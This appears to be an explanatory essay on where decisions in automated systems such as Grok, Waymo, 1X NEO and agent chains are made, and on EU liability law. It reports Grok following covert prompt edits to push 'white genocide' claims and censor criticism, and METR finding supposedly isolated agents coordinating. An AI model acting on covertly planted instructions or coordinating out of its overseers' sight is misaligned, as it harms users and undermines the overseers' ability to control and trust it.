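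*Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* quotes a statement in which Amazon called the reports "erroneous". Amazon denied that anyone watched shoppers live. It said its staff annotated video to improve the model and checked "a small portion of shopping visits" from recordings.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. The figure of 700 could be right even if nobody watched live, because a reviewer can check a recording after the customer has left and before the receipt goes out. The two sides disagree about how many visits staff reviewed, but they may have had different years in mind. The purpose of the reviews also matters, because an employee who labels video for training helps set the system's policy, while one who corrects a bill makes a momentary choice about what that customer pays. Even a review rate of 70 per cent would not show how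 often a reviewer changed the bill.

The robot maker 1X is more open about its remote staff. It sells a humanoid household robot to early buyers for $20,000. 1X's *NEO* describes the robot as working "autonomously by default", with a human "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it does not know. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* explains that the experts wear virtual-reality headsets and operate the robot at times the owner has scheduled. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, has admitted that remote operators will do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a robot may be autonomous by default and still complete few chores on its own.

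During an expert session, the view that the centre decides is almost literally true. A person elsewhere picks the movements and the robot makes them. The owner still decides when an operator may connect and which chores to do, and she can close off rooms or have the people in them blurred. 1X also trains the robot on recordings from customers' homes, so these sessions may affect the robot's policy too.

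### One edit, and the replies change everywhere

A company can change a chatbot's policy faster than that, without retraining the model, by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a hosted model receives with each user's message. The next reply follows the new text.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at Elon Musk's xAI changed the prompt of Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, video games and a streaming service's new name. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) describes a test by Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. She posted a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received an answer about South Africa. Chatbot replies normally vary, but Grok's kept making nearly identical points,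 so she inferred that someone had programmed it to give that answer.

xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprints, supported her. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to close that gap, to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock and to publish Grok's prompts from then on. It did not name the person responsible or say exactly what the new text was.

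This was close to a natural experiment. People kept asking Grok about all sorts of things, but according to xAI, the prompt had changed. Grok's replies changed with it, and the altered replies appeared to have stopped by the following day, after a fix. An employee had already edited the prompt in February without asking anyone for confirmation, telling Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, according to Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI.

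In July 2025 another update, which was live for 16 hours, led Grok to post antisemitic remarks. xAI traced the fault to code that ran before the model received any input, and described it as "independent of the underlying language model", NDTV reported. This supports the view that the centre decides, since the company had changed how Grok behaved in public without changing the model.

However, the people who edit a prompt may have poor control over its effects. Golbeck thought that whoever wrote the May instruction had made a mistake, because the answer came up much more often than it was supposed to. According to KEYT, one of the July instructions told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". That instruction contains no antisemitism, but xAI said that the update had also exposed Grok to extremist posts by X users and that Grok had repeated their views. Waymo's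 recall suggests that the same may be true of cars. The company announced a correction for its fifth-generation software in December 2025, but a car running that generation still passed the school bus in Austin a month later.

Outsiders often learn of such edits only when the replies become strange. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI and Anthropic published prompts for their chatbots, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not for their most advanced systems. Even published prompts can omit edits. Willison could not find the sentence about political correctness in the history of xAI's published prompts, and he blamed the company's practice of updating the public copy by hand.

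### Power over the whole fleet

An operator that can stop one machine can usually stop them all. Waymo ordered its cars to park during the San Francisco blackout. KEYT reported that xAI froze Grok's account on X in July 2025, although people could still talk to the bot in a private tab. A car cannot stop the centre. On this argument, the centre is in charge even when it sends no orders, because the machines do only what it has chosen not to prevent.

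But permitting an action is a weak form of deciding it. A railway signaller can hold every train on a line without deciding how hard any driver brakes. The centre's power to stop a fleet also depends on its connection to the machines.

Markey warned that hostile actors who took over an overseas assistance centre might obtain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", in a statement quoted in Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. That seems to overstate what a Waymo assistant can do. An intruder at the centre could give false answers to every car that requested help, and the Austin case suggests that some cars would act on them, but the intruder could not steer a car that had not requested help. Control of the software updates would be far more dangerous, because an update can change how a car evaluates all its inputs, including advice it would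 otherwise have rejected.

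## The view that no single place decides

The companies and their critics disagree about whether the machine or the centre decides, but both sides assume that one or the other does. Other writers think this assumption is often wrong. An outcome can depend on several components that different people built and run, and perhaps none of those people decided it.

The oldest form of this argument is about people. In "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing: when many people contribute to a harm, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The online notes *The Problem of Many Hands* list a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson that had already applied the phrase to public officials. Nissenbaum argued that software makes the problem worse, because teams and companies usually write it and often build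 in parts from elsewhere. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. Its software was faulty, but the manufacturer had also removed mechanical safety locks found in earlier models and was slow to believe the hospitals.

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) explain that Nissenbaum's argument rests on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's theory of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in causing it. Many hands make it hard to see who caused the harm, and the habit of treating bugs as inevitable makes it hard to see who was at fault. Nissenbaum named two more barriers to accountability: people blame the computer itself, and software firms claim ownership of their products while denying liability for them. She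 wanted to restore accountability, so a firm that cites many hands in its own defence is using her argument for the opposite purpose.

### Several companies in one answer

In 1996 a company could still buy a component and build it into a finished product. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that cloud services changed this, because a supplier now keeps running and controlling its component while other firms' products depend on it. They write that there is typically "no one actor in overall control of a supply chain". Even a home thermostat may act on data from a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that other people own.

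A single sentence from the hotel's reception robot can depend on decisions made in several places. Suppose it tells a guest, "I'm sorry, no room is ready, but you can check in from 15:00." The hotel supplied the time. The maker's training made the model likely to follow the manager's instructions when a guest pleads with it. The cloud host chose which version of the model was running that morning. "No room is ready" came from a housekeeping program, whose supplier decided what "ready" means. If a room counts as ready only after an inspection, a room that a cleaner finished at ten may still not be listed as ready, and the manager may not know why.

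None of these firms can see the whole chain. Each generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and her co-authors call this limit the firm's "accountability horizon". The chain may also differ from one use to the next. A service that detects a face in a video might send the image to a second service to identify the person, and the result might set off an alarm on a third. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, because some risks appear only when the parts run together. Outsiders know even less, and according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have done relatively little to document which organisations supply which others.

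However, Cobbe and colleagues don't treat all the organisations in a chain as equal. Amazon, Microsoft and Google may each appear at several points in one chain, and a hotel depends on such a provider far more than the reverse. Some suppliers have no meaningful effect on the outcome. The team recommends finding out which parts of a chain are key to its outcome and which could be swapped without affecting it, which is close to the counterfactual test. They also accept that a single organisation may sometimes be the right one to hold to account. Their paper is therefore good evidence that control is spread out, but not that everyone has a little of it. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell concludes from the paper that most proposed rules are written for a single target with power over the system, and that such a target may not exist.

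### One request through a chain of agents

Software agents can spread a decision in the same way within a few seconds, even inside one company. Suppose the hotel replaces its single model with an orchestrator, two sub-agents and a tool. This time the guest has paid for early arrival, and a cleaner finished room 412 at 10:25.

At 10:40 the guest asks for her room. The orchestrator sends one question to a booking agent, which finds the payment and returns "entitled". It sends another to a housekeeping agent, which calls the tool, a room-status list. The list refreshes every half hour, most recently at 10:15, and shows no clean rooms, so the agent returns "none ready". The orchestrator's instructions are to offer a room if the guest is entitled to one and one is ready, and otherwise to give the standard check-in time. The robot tells her to come back at 15:00.

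| Component | What it had | What it could have changed | What it could not have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The request, "entitled" and "none ready" | It could have ordered a second check before refusing a guest who had paid | The age of the list, which it never received |
| Booking agent | The booking and the payment | Nothing that would have helped, since its answer was correct | Whether the list showed a clean room |
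| Housekeeping agent | The list and the time of its last refresh | It could have reported that the list was 25 minutes old | The refusal rule, or the fact that it received no word of the payment |
| Room-status tool | The cleaners' entries up to 10:15 | A fresher list would have included room 412 | What the agents did with the list |

The orchestrator, the housekeeping agent and the tool each made the difference under the counterfactual test, because a suitable change to any of them would probably have given the guest her room. The test therefore doesn't identify a single deciding component. The refusal was wrong even though every component followed its instructions. The orchestrator had the information that she had paid, and the housekeeping agent had the information that the list was old, but no component had both.

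Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that in a system of agents, the whole delegation chain produces the decision. In a simpler system, a rule or model turns data into an answer, so a log can record the decision as one event. The delegation chain forms a graph of smaller decisions, each with its own inputs, reasoning and output, and there is no single point at which to record the overall decision. The orchestrator has nominal authority but a limited view of how the sub-agents reached their answers, and the sub-agents lack the wider context. Logs tend to show what each agent did but not why it had permission to do it. If a sub-agent is another company's hosted model, the orchestrator cannot make that company reveal more.

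He also rated four types of system on six kinds of evidence needed to reconstruct a decision. A system of written rules produces five of the six automatically, a learned model combined with written rules produces three, a learned model with a human reviewer produces one, and a system of agents produces none. Autonomy alone does not explain the order, because the model with written rules does not require human review yet leaves better evidence than the model with a reviewer. Its evidence is better because its rules include the thresholds they apply.

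The ratings are one independent researcher's analysis, and he did no experiment. They also measure evidence rather than control. If the orchestrator had ignored both sub-agents and refused the guest anyway, it alone would have made the decision, however poor the logs were. Solozobov gives his lowest rating only to systems whose agents decide how to divide a task. A hotel system that always sends the same two questions may leave more evidence. Engineers with inside access also have methods for tracing which agent caused a failure.

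Such elaborate systems were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, and found that few deliberately built systems of agents that coordinate with each other. Coding tools were an exception, since some create several worker agents to handle parts of a task at once. Some of the customer-facing systems in the report work in stages. A router agent might hand a query to a specialist, which then receives the whole original context, and often only one agent is active at a time. In such a system, the housekeeping agent would have had the information that the guest had paid. The argument from delegation chains therefore applies better to what companies may build next than to the systems most customers met in 2026.

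### Every agent within its limit

A bank can check each of its agents, find nothing wrong and still treat one group of customers unfairly. Suppose three agents screen loan applications one after another, and 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. The bank requires each agent's pass rate for group B to be at least 0.90 times its pass rate for group A. For the whole process, the ratio must be at least 0.80.

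| Stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Group B's pass rate at this stage ÷ group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| After the identity agent | 900 | 820 | 0.91 |
| After the affordability agent | 720 | 600 | 0.91 |
| After the fraud agent | 540 | 410 | 0.91 |

Each agent is within its limit, but the bank approves 54 per cent of group A and 41 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.76, which breaks the overall rule. The agents' ratios multiply, so small differences that are acceptable individually produce a large one together. If the bank removed any one of the three agents and the other two kept the same pass rates, the overall ratio would rise to about 0.83 and the process would comply. Each agent is therefore a cause under the counterfactual test, although none broke the rule by itself.

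de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, call this kind of failure non-compositionality: every component passes its own check, and the joint outcome still breaks a rule that applies to the whole. Their proof uses lending agents that mark down applicants they know little about:

score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

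Suppose two applicants have the same estimate, 0.60, but the uncertainty is 0.30 for the one with a long credit history and 0.65 for the one with a short history. If the agent's caution is 0.3, their scores are 0.51 and about 0.41, so only the applicant with the long history reaches a pass mark of 0.45. The agent's check tests only whether applicants with the same score get the same decision, and it passes every time. If one group tends to have shorter histories, the bank will approve fewer of its members even when they are just as likely to repay.

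The team then simulated 200 such agents that adjusted their caution in response to a shared signal about the bank's losses. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from the limit of 5 percentage points to 41, even though every agent always passed its own check. When a monitor tracked the combined approvals and restricted some agents each time the gap exceeded the limit, the gap stayed at 5.2 points.

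These results are less surprising than they look, because a growing gap was built into the simulation. The team, who work at the bank Santander's AI lab, set the agents' caution to rise on average over time. They gave the monitor perfect knowledge of the gap, and they say they are not estimating real effects on lending. The proof also works just as well with one agent. A single lender that used this formula would produce a gap and still pass its own check, because the check never compares the groups. The proof therefore shows that a check can miss a harm, but not that the harm comes from combining agents. In the three-stage example the harm does come from combining them, since no agent produces more than a small part of the gap.

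The team's list of six such failures also includes permissions that are reasonable separately but dangerous together. A hotel might let one agent read guests' records and another send emails to outside firms. Neither agent can leak a record alone, but together they can if the first can pass text to the second.

### The people who designed the chain

One objection is that somebody designed the chain. The bank chose to put three agents in a row and gave each a limit of 0.90. It could have kept the overall ratio just above 0.80 by setting each limit at 0.93. The hotel set the orchestrator's refusal rule, chose a list that refreshes every half hour and can switch the robot off. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement "singular governance", in which one organisation sets every agent's goals and permissions and has authority over the whole system. On this argument, the decision lies with the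 organisation that sets the policy and can override the system, even if the momentary choice is spread over four components.

The usual reply is that someone can set a policy without foreseeing or choosing what follows from it. The hotel manager never decided that a guest who had paid should be turned away while a clean room stood empty, and she would have been annoyed to hear of it. Similarly, xAI chose the text of its July 2025 update to Grok but presumably did not choose the antisemitic remarks that followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident she could not have avoided, and that computers can obscure how a person's act led to its consequences. The manager could have avoided this refusal only if she had known how often the list refreshed.

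Even an organisation that controls all its agents can misjudge how they will interact. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that were supposed to be isolated had coordinated with one another. Designers also can't always check a system in advance. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite a proof about how hard this is for systems that reach a joint decision in a sequence of steps. No efficient general method is known for working out whether such a system can produce an outcome for which no individual agent is responsible. That result concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't excuse a bank with only three agents from checking its system.

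The reply also weakens with time. When the hotel first turns away a guest who has paid, its manager can fairly say that nobody foresaw it. After the tenth complaint, leaving the list on a half-hour cycle is much closer to choosing the result. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes to divide responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, whatever its legal role. Of these, knowledge changes fastest, because every complaint that reaches the manager adds to it.

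The objection is weakest when the chain crosses from one organisation to another, because the whole chain may have no designer. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that meet under rules their owners have agreed from agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority over them. Suppose a travel agency's agent deals with a hotel's. The hotel's agent reports that no room is ready, so the agency's agent moves the guest to another hotel. The hotel's agent then releases her room because she no longer has a booking, and she loses a room that was clean at 10:25. Each firm wrote a sensible rule for its own agent and could have stopped that agent, but neither set the policy for the pair.

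## The view that a named company should answer wherever the decision was made

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt 812.02 dollars because of a chatbot's mistake, although nobody had told the tribunal how the chatbot worked. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare after their trip, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it also linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, paid 1,630.36 dollars for two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused a refund.

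In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, summarized this in his own words as a suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot just a part of the airline's website and the airline responsible for everything on it.

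Rivers had to find the airline at fault, and he did so because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He could reach that finding without knowing whether a language model or a written script had produced the reply, or whose computer it ran on. His ruling carries limited weight elsewhere because, as Business Law Today points out, it is not a court decision.

The same reasoning can be made into a general rule that a company answers for a machine because of its role, wherever the decision was made. The case for this rule starts with the injured person's limited knowledge. A hotel guest can read the maker's name on the reception robot, but she cannot discover that a housekeeping list last refreshed at 10:15. The maker chose its suppliers, can require access to their records in its contracts, and can insure against claims. If the law names the maker in advance, the guest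 can claim from it and leave it to recover the money from whichever supplier was at fault.

### How far a product extends

The European Union has written roles of this kind into its law on defective products, the *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. Under the directive, a manufacturer has to compensate people for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defective product, even if nobody was careless. Software counts as a product. Remote computers complicate this, because a manufacturer could claim that it sold only the machine and that the fault lay in a separate service.

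The directive deals with this through the idea of a related service, which is a digital service connected to a product that could not perform at least one of its functions without it. Such a service counts as a component if it is within the manufacturer's control, which includes services that the manufacturer allows another company to supply. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the version prepared for signature, give the examples of live traffic data in a navigation system and a voice assistant that controls other products.

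The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets security duties for connected products and draws a similar boundary. Its term "remote data processing" also covers only processing without which the product would lose a function, but the manufacturer, or someone acting on its behalf, must have developed the software.

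Both tests check whether the machine would lose a function if the remote part were removed. Like the removal test for pairs of robots, they measure what a machine can still do, not where its decisions are made. They do not count a training centre that the machine no longer needs, but that matters little for liability because the trained software is itself part of the product.

A robot vacuum might map rooms with its own software but need the maker's server before its owner can start it from work. Without the server, the vacuum still cleans when she presses the button, but it loses one function, so the server is a related service under the directive. The Cyber Resilience Act also covers the server, since its recitals mention remote control of smart-home devices. If the vacuum also obeys another company's voice assistant, the two laws apply different tests. Under the directive, the assistant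 is part of the vacuum if the maker authorised the connection, but not if the maker only made it technically possible. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the assistant is not part of the vacuum if the other company designed it independently. The owner's broadband is not a related service, but a vacuum that became dangerous whenever the connection dropped could still be defective.

A robotaxi is harder to classify. Without the centre it would still steer and brake, but it might not receive a booking or get past an obstacle it could not interpret. The booking software and live map data pass the test fairly easily. Remote assistance is doubtful, because the directive covers digital services and an assistant is a person. This may matter less than it seems, because the manufacturer is responsible for the whole car. An injured child's family could argue that a car which passes a school bus because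 of a wrong "No" is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A company that runs its own cars instead of selling them is also a manufacturer under the directive. The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply here, because it exempts cars covered by the EU's vehicle-safety regulation.

The test is easy to apply to a chat app, which cannot answer without the hosted model. The test is hardly necessary here, because the directive's recitals treat software as a product even when customers reach it only through the cloud. But the recitals also exclude mere information, so it is uncertain how a court would treat an injury that followed from a chatbot's bad advice. If the app's developer rents the model from another company and the model is defective, both companies can be liable. The Cyber Resilience Act again covers less than the directive. It includes a server program that the app's developer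 built, but not a cloud service that someone else designed outside the developer's responsibility.

Under the directive, manufacturers also keep control of a product for as long as they can update it. They can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. That defence fails if the defect came from an update, a related service or the lack of a necessary safety update, so long as these were within the manufacturer's control. A company that can still set a machine's policy after selling it therefore continues to answer for that policy.

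### Start dates and late governments

The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The text originally gave the date as after 9 December, while the 1985 directive covered products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The EU corrected the date in May 2026. The Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted, applies in full from 11 December 2027.

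Machines already in use stay under the old product liability rules unless an update substantially modifies them, in which case the recitals treat them as new from that moment. A modification is substantial, for example, if it makes the product more dangerous and changes what the product does in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee. An update could therefore bring a robotaxi fleet from 2025 under the new directive without anyone replacing a car.

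A directive takes effect through national laws, and many governments were slow to pass them. With less than four months until the 9 December deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reported that three member states had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no progress that the law firm knew of. Germany published its act on 27 October. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported that the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported the same day that Ireland had not published even a draft. A person injured in a country without the new law would generally have to rely on the older national rules.

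Britain is further behind. Its Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed on 8 October 2026 that software and AI systems count as products too. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the commission's final report is due in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

### Who bears the cost of secrecy

Suppose a luggage robot at the hotel drives over a guest's foot. She has a video and a hospital report, but she does not know whether the robot's own software or a remote planner chose the path. The European Union directive lets her ask the court to order the robot's maker to disclose relevant evidence, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the maker to present the evidence in a form she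 can understand.

The court presumes that the robot was defective if the maker does not comply, if the robot obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule, for example by lacking a log that the law required. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused her injury if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of harm.

Even if the maker discloses everything, the guest might still face a neural network that nobody can explain. Another presumption covers claimants who face excessive difficulties of this kind. They have to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and the European Union recitals add that they need not explain how the AI system works. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The guest therefore starts with the burden of proof, but a maker that keeps poor records will find it harder to show that it isn't liable.

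Rivers used a simpler version of the same reasoning against Air Canada. The airline disputed the amount of the claim but produced no evidence of its bereavement fares. Rivers inferred that the evidence would not have helped its case and accepted the figure Moffatt had heard from an employee, 380 dollars per flight.

How much evidence a claimant can obtain will depend partly on the country. As Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, Denmark's draft law lets courts order a company to compile new documents from information it holds. Finland's draft limits orders to existing evidence and rules out fines for refusing to comply.

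Germany goes further than the directive on disclosure. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts can also order third parties, such as suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence. The injured guest could sue the robot's maker and still seek records from the company that hosted the planner. That company could refuse to reveal its trade secrets, though, and its failure to disclose would not create a presumption of a defect. The maker has a strong reason to secure access to its suppliers' logs by contract before anyone is hurt.

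### Provider and deployer

Moffatt could not have used the new directive, because its recitals exclude purely financial loss. They also exclude discrimination, so loan applicants whom a bank's agents treated unfairly would need other laws. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers some of these cases and also assigns duties by role, but it relies mainly on supervision and fines rather than compensation.

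Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. The maker of the reception robot is therefore its provider, and the hotel is its deployer. The firm behind the hosted model is that model's provider. Because the Product Liability Directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, the two laws will often make the same company responsible.

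A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The hotel would do none of these by changing the check-in time in the robot's instructions. But if it used the same model to rank job applicants, it would probably become a provider, because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. The original provider would generally still have to supply information and technical help. The hotel might not notice that it had become a provider, since rewriting a page of instructions could be enough.

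These duties also do not apply yet. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* gives the postponed dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone software and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Italy has meanwhile made its own compensation rules. Since 30 September 2026, people harmed by an AI system there have been able to use a presumption of causation and claim directly from the responsible company's insurer.

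The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including how hard it is to assign responsibility along a chain of suppliers. Members of the parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

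### Roles agreed before anything goes wrong

Even perfect evidence may not show which agent in a system of software agents caused a harm. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why investigators may fail to find that agent. The record may have gaps, or it may be complete but too complex for anyone to pick out the decisive step. In other cases, as with the hotel's chain of agents, there was no decisive step, and only the whole set of agents can count as the cause, which they call diffuse causation.

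Their framework of August 2026 therefore recommends that organisations decide in advance who will be accountable. Accountability can attach to "pre-allocated roles, system owners, approval authorities, or control owners" without anyone first having to find a decisive actor. The hotel could have made its front-office manager accountable for every refusal of a guest who had paid for early arrival. The guest who was turned away while room 412 stood empty would then have had someone to answer her complaint. The framework offers this as one of several possible safeguards and does not test how well it works.

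Accountability by role also depends on being able to trace an agent to its owner. Inside one organisation, this can fail for reasons as mundane as several agents sharing a login. When several firms are involved, each holds only its own part of the record. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared system of identities and logs, in which each firm signs the record of what its agents did. The signature would commit the firm to that account of events, though it would not prove the account true.

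On the open internet, nobody has the authority to give every agent an identity. Security researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. A rule that a named company must answer for a decision is of little use to someone harmed by an agent whose owner is unknown.

Under the EU's product liability directive, if a product's maker is outside the EU, the importer and the maker's authorised representative are also liable. If neither exists in the EU, so is the firm that stores and ships the product. A shop can become liable if it fails to name a responsible company or its own supplier within a month. These rules work well for a vacuum that passed through a warehouse, but less well for a free software agent that someone downloaded and ran at home, because the directive does not cover open-source software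 developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

### The nearest human

Assigning responsibility by role can be unjust when the person in the role has little power. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside it, but she argues that in an automated system the nearest human operator may protect the technology by absorbing the blame.

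After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the test driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators listed the driver's distraction first among the causes, but they criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against inattention. The remote assistant who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin could be blamed in a similar way, as could the hotel's supervisor, who in theory could have corrected any reply in eight lobbies.

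Making the company liable removes part of the problem, because a claimant who can rely on a defect does not have to prove that an employee was careless. But the company can still discipline the employee, and prosecutors can still charge individuals. Italy's new decree makes it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk system if this endangers people's lives or safety. Its effect will depend largely on whether prosecutors apply it to the people who set staffing levels or to the staff themselves.

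A better defence is to give the role to someone with the power to change the outcome. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a named person on every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. It says this person should be senior, the record should include any earlier warnings, and the aim is not to blame one person for an institution's failure. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers need the authority to stop a system and a limit on how much they have to review. By these standards, the hotel's supervisor, who has about two seconds to read each reply, is the wrong person to name, and the executive who assigned her eight lobbies would be a better choice.

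Small companies can end up in much the same position as the test driver. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app he built with an AI coding tool, argues that the new product liability rules matter more to small software makers than the AI Act does. A small robot maker might compensate a guest for a fault in a large cloud company's model and then find that its contract prevents it from recovering the money from that company. The directive bars companies from limiting their liability towards injured people, but it mostly leaves claims between companies to contracts and national law.

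### Paying for a fault that nobody has found

Moffatt received compensation without anyone explaining why the chatbot had contradicted the airline's page. A court applying the directive may also presume a defect without locating it. A company may even prefer paying a claim to opening its records. Compensation settles who bears the loss, but an engineer cannot learn from it whether to correct the model, the instructions or a list that refreshes too slowly.

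The usual reply is that the company that pays has both a reason to find the fault and the access to do so. How strong that reason is depends on how many people claim:

expected payout = people harmed × share who claim × average award

If a chatbot misled 10,000 travellers and each lost 650 dollars, they would lose 6.5 million dollars in total. If one in a hundred claimed, the airline would pay 65,000 dollars, and an investigation that cost 100,000 would not be worthwhile on those figures alone. Bad publicity might make it worthwhile. In Moffatt's case, a complaint was enough to get the airline's attention. In February 2023, a year before the ruling, an employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

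Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a record explaining a decision provides answerability, but that accountability also requires that the explanation can lead to a consequence, such as a correction or a sanction. Liability alone can impose a consequence without an explanation, so investigators, and regulators with powers of inspection, may have to supply one.

The companies can also dispute which part failed after the victim has been paid. If the luggage robot's maker tries to recover its money from the company that supplied the planner, the supplier can defend itself by proving that the robot's design or the maker's instructions caused the defect. Both companies then have reason to produce logs that the guest could not have obtained herself. The directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their appeal courts, but most disputes between companies never get that far. If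 the companies settle privately, other hotels with the same robot may not learn what went wrong.

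## What happens when the connection fails

Someone without access to a company's logs can learn something about where a machine's decisions are made by watching what it does when it loses its link to the centre. Losing the link removes the centre, much as the counterfactual test requires, and any passer-by can see the result.

If the machine carries on with a task, it did not need the centre for that task at that moment. If it stops, an outside observer cannot tell whether it needed the centre or was designed to stop whenever it lost contact, even if it could have continued.

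The hotel's reception robot falls silent if it loses the hosted model, because nothing on board can compose a reply. If the model still answers and only the supervisor's screen fails, the robot could go on talking to guests, but a cautious manager might have set it to stop whenever nobody is watching. A guest would meet a silent robot in both cases, although in the second the supervisor would hardly ever have changed a reply. Such a rule can be sensible because it stops a machine from acting when nobody can override it. If a car keeps driving after it loses contact, for example, nobody at the centre can stop it.

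A machine that keeps working after the connection fails may also be less independent than it looks. It may be using a policy that the centre sent last week, or finishing an instruction that arrived just before the break. The robot that Liu and colleagues simulated fetches its targets in advance, so it would keep moving through a short failure and run out of targets in a long one.

The way a machine stops gives some further clues, but each of them can mislead.

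| What a car does | What this suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | It did not need the centre for this task | It is following an earlier instruction |
| Stops only at difficult places | It is waiting for advice | It received advice and rejected it |
| Drives to the kerb and parks | It can steer and plan by itself | A person at the centre guided it there before the link failed |
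| Stops at once, wherever it is | It lost something it needed | It obeyed a rule to stop |

An engineer with a test track could separate most of these explanations by cutting the link to some cars and not to others, then repeating the trial with the link working and the assistants silent. The public has had to rely on evidence from accidents.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly one-third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requests that a remote assistant confirm its choice before the car crosses. With so many lights out at once, these requests spiked and a backlog formed. Waymo admits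 that the slow replies sometimes added to congestion on streets already overwhelmed.

By then, city officials were urging residents to stay off the roads. Waymo suspended its service in the area, ordered the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to its depots in waves.

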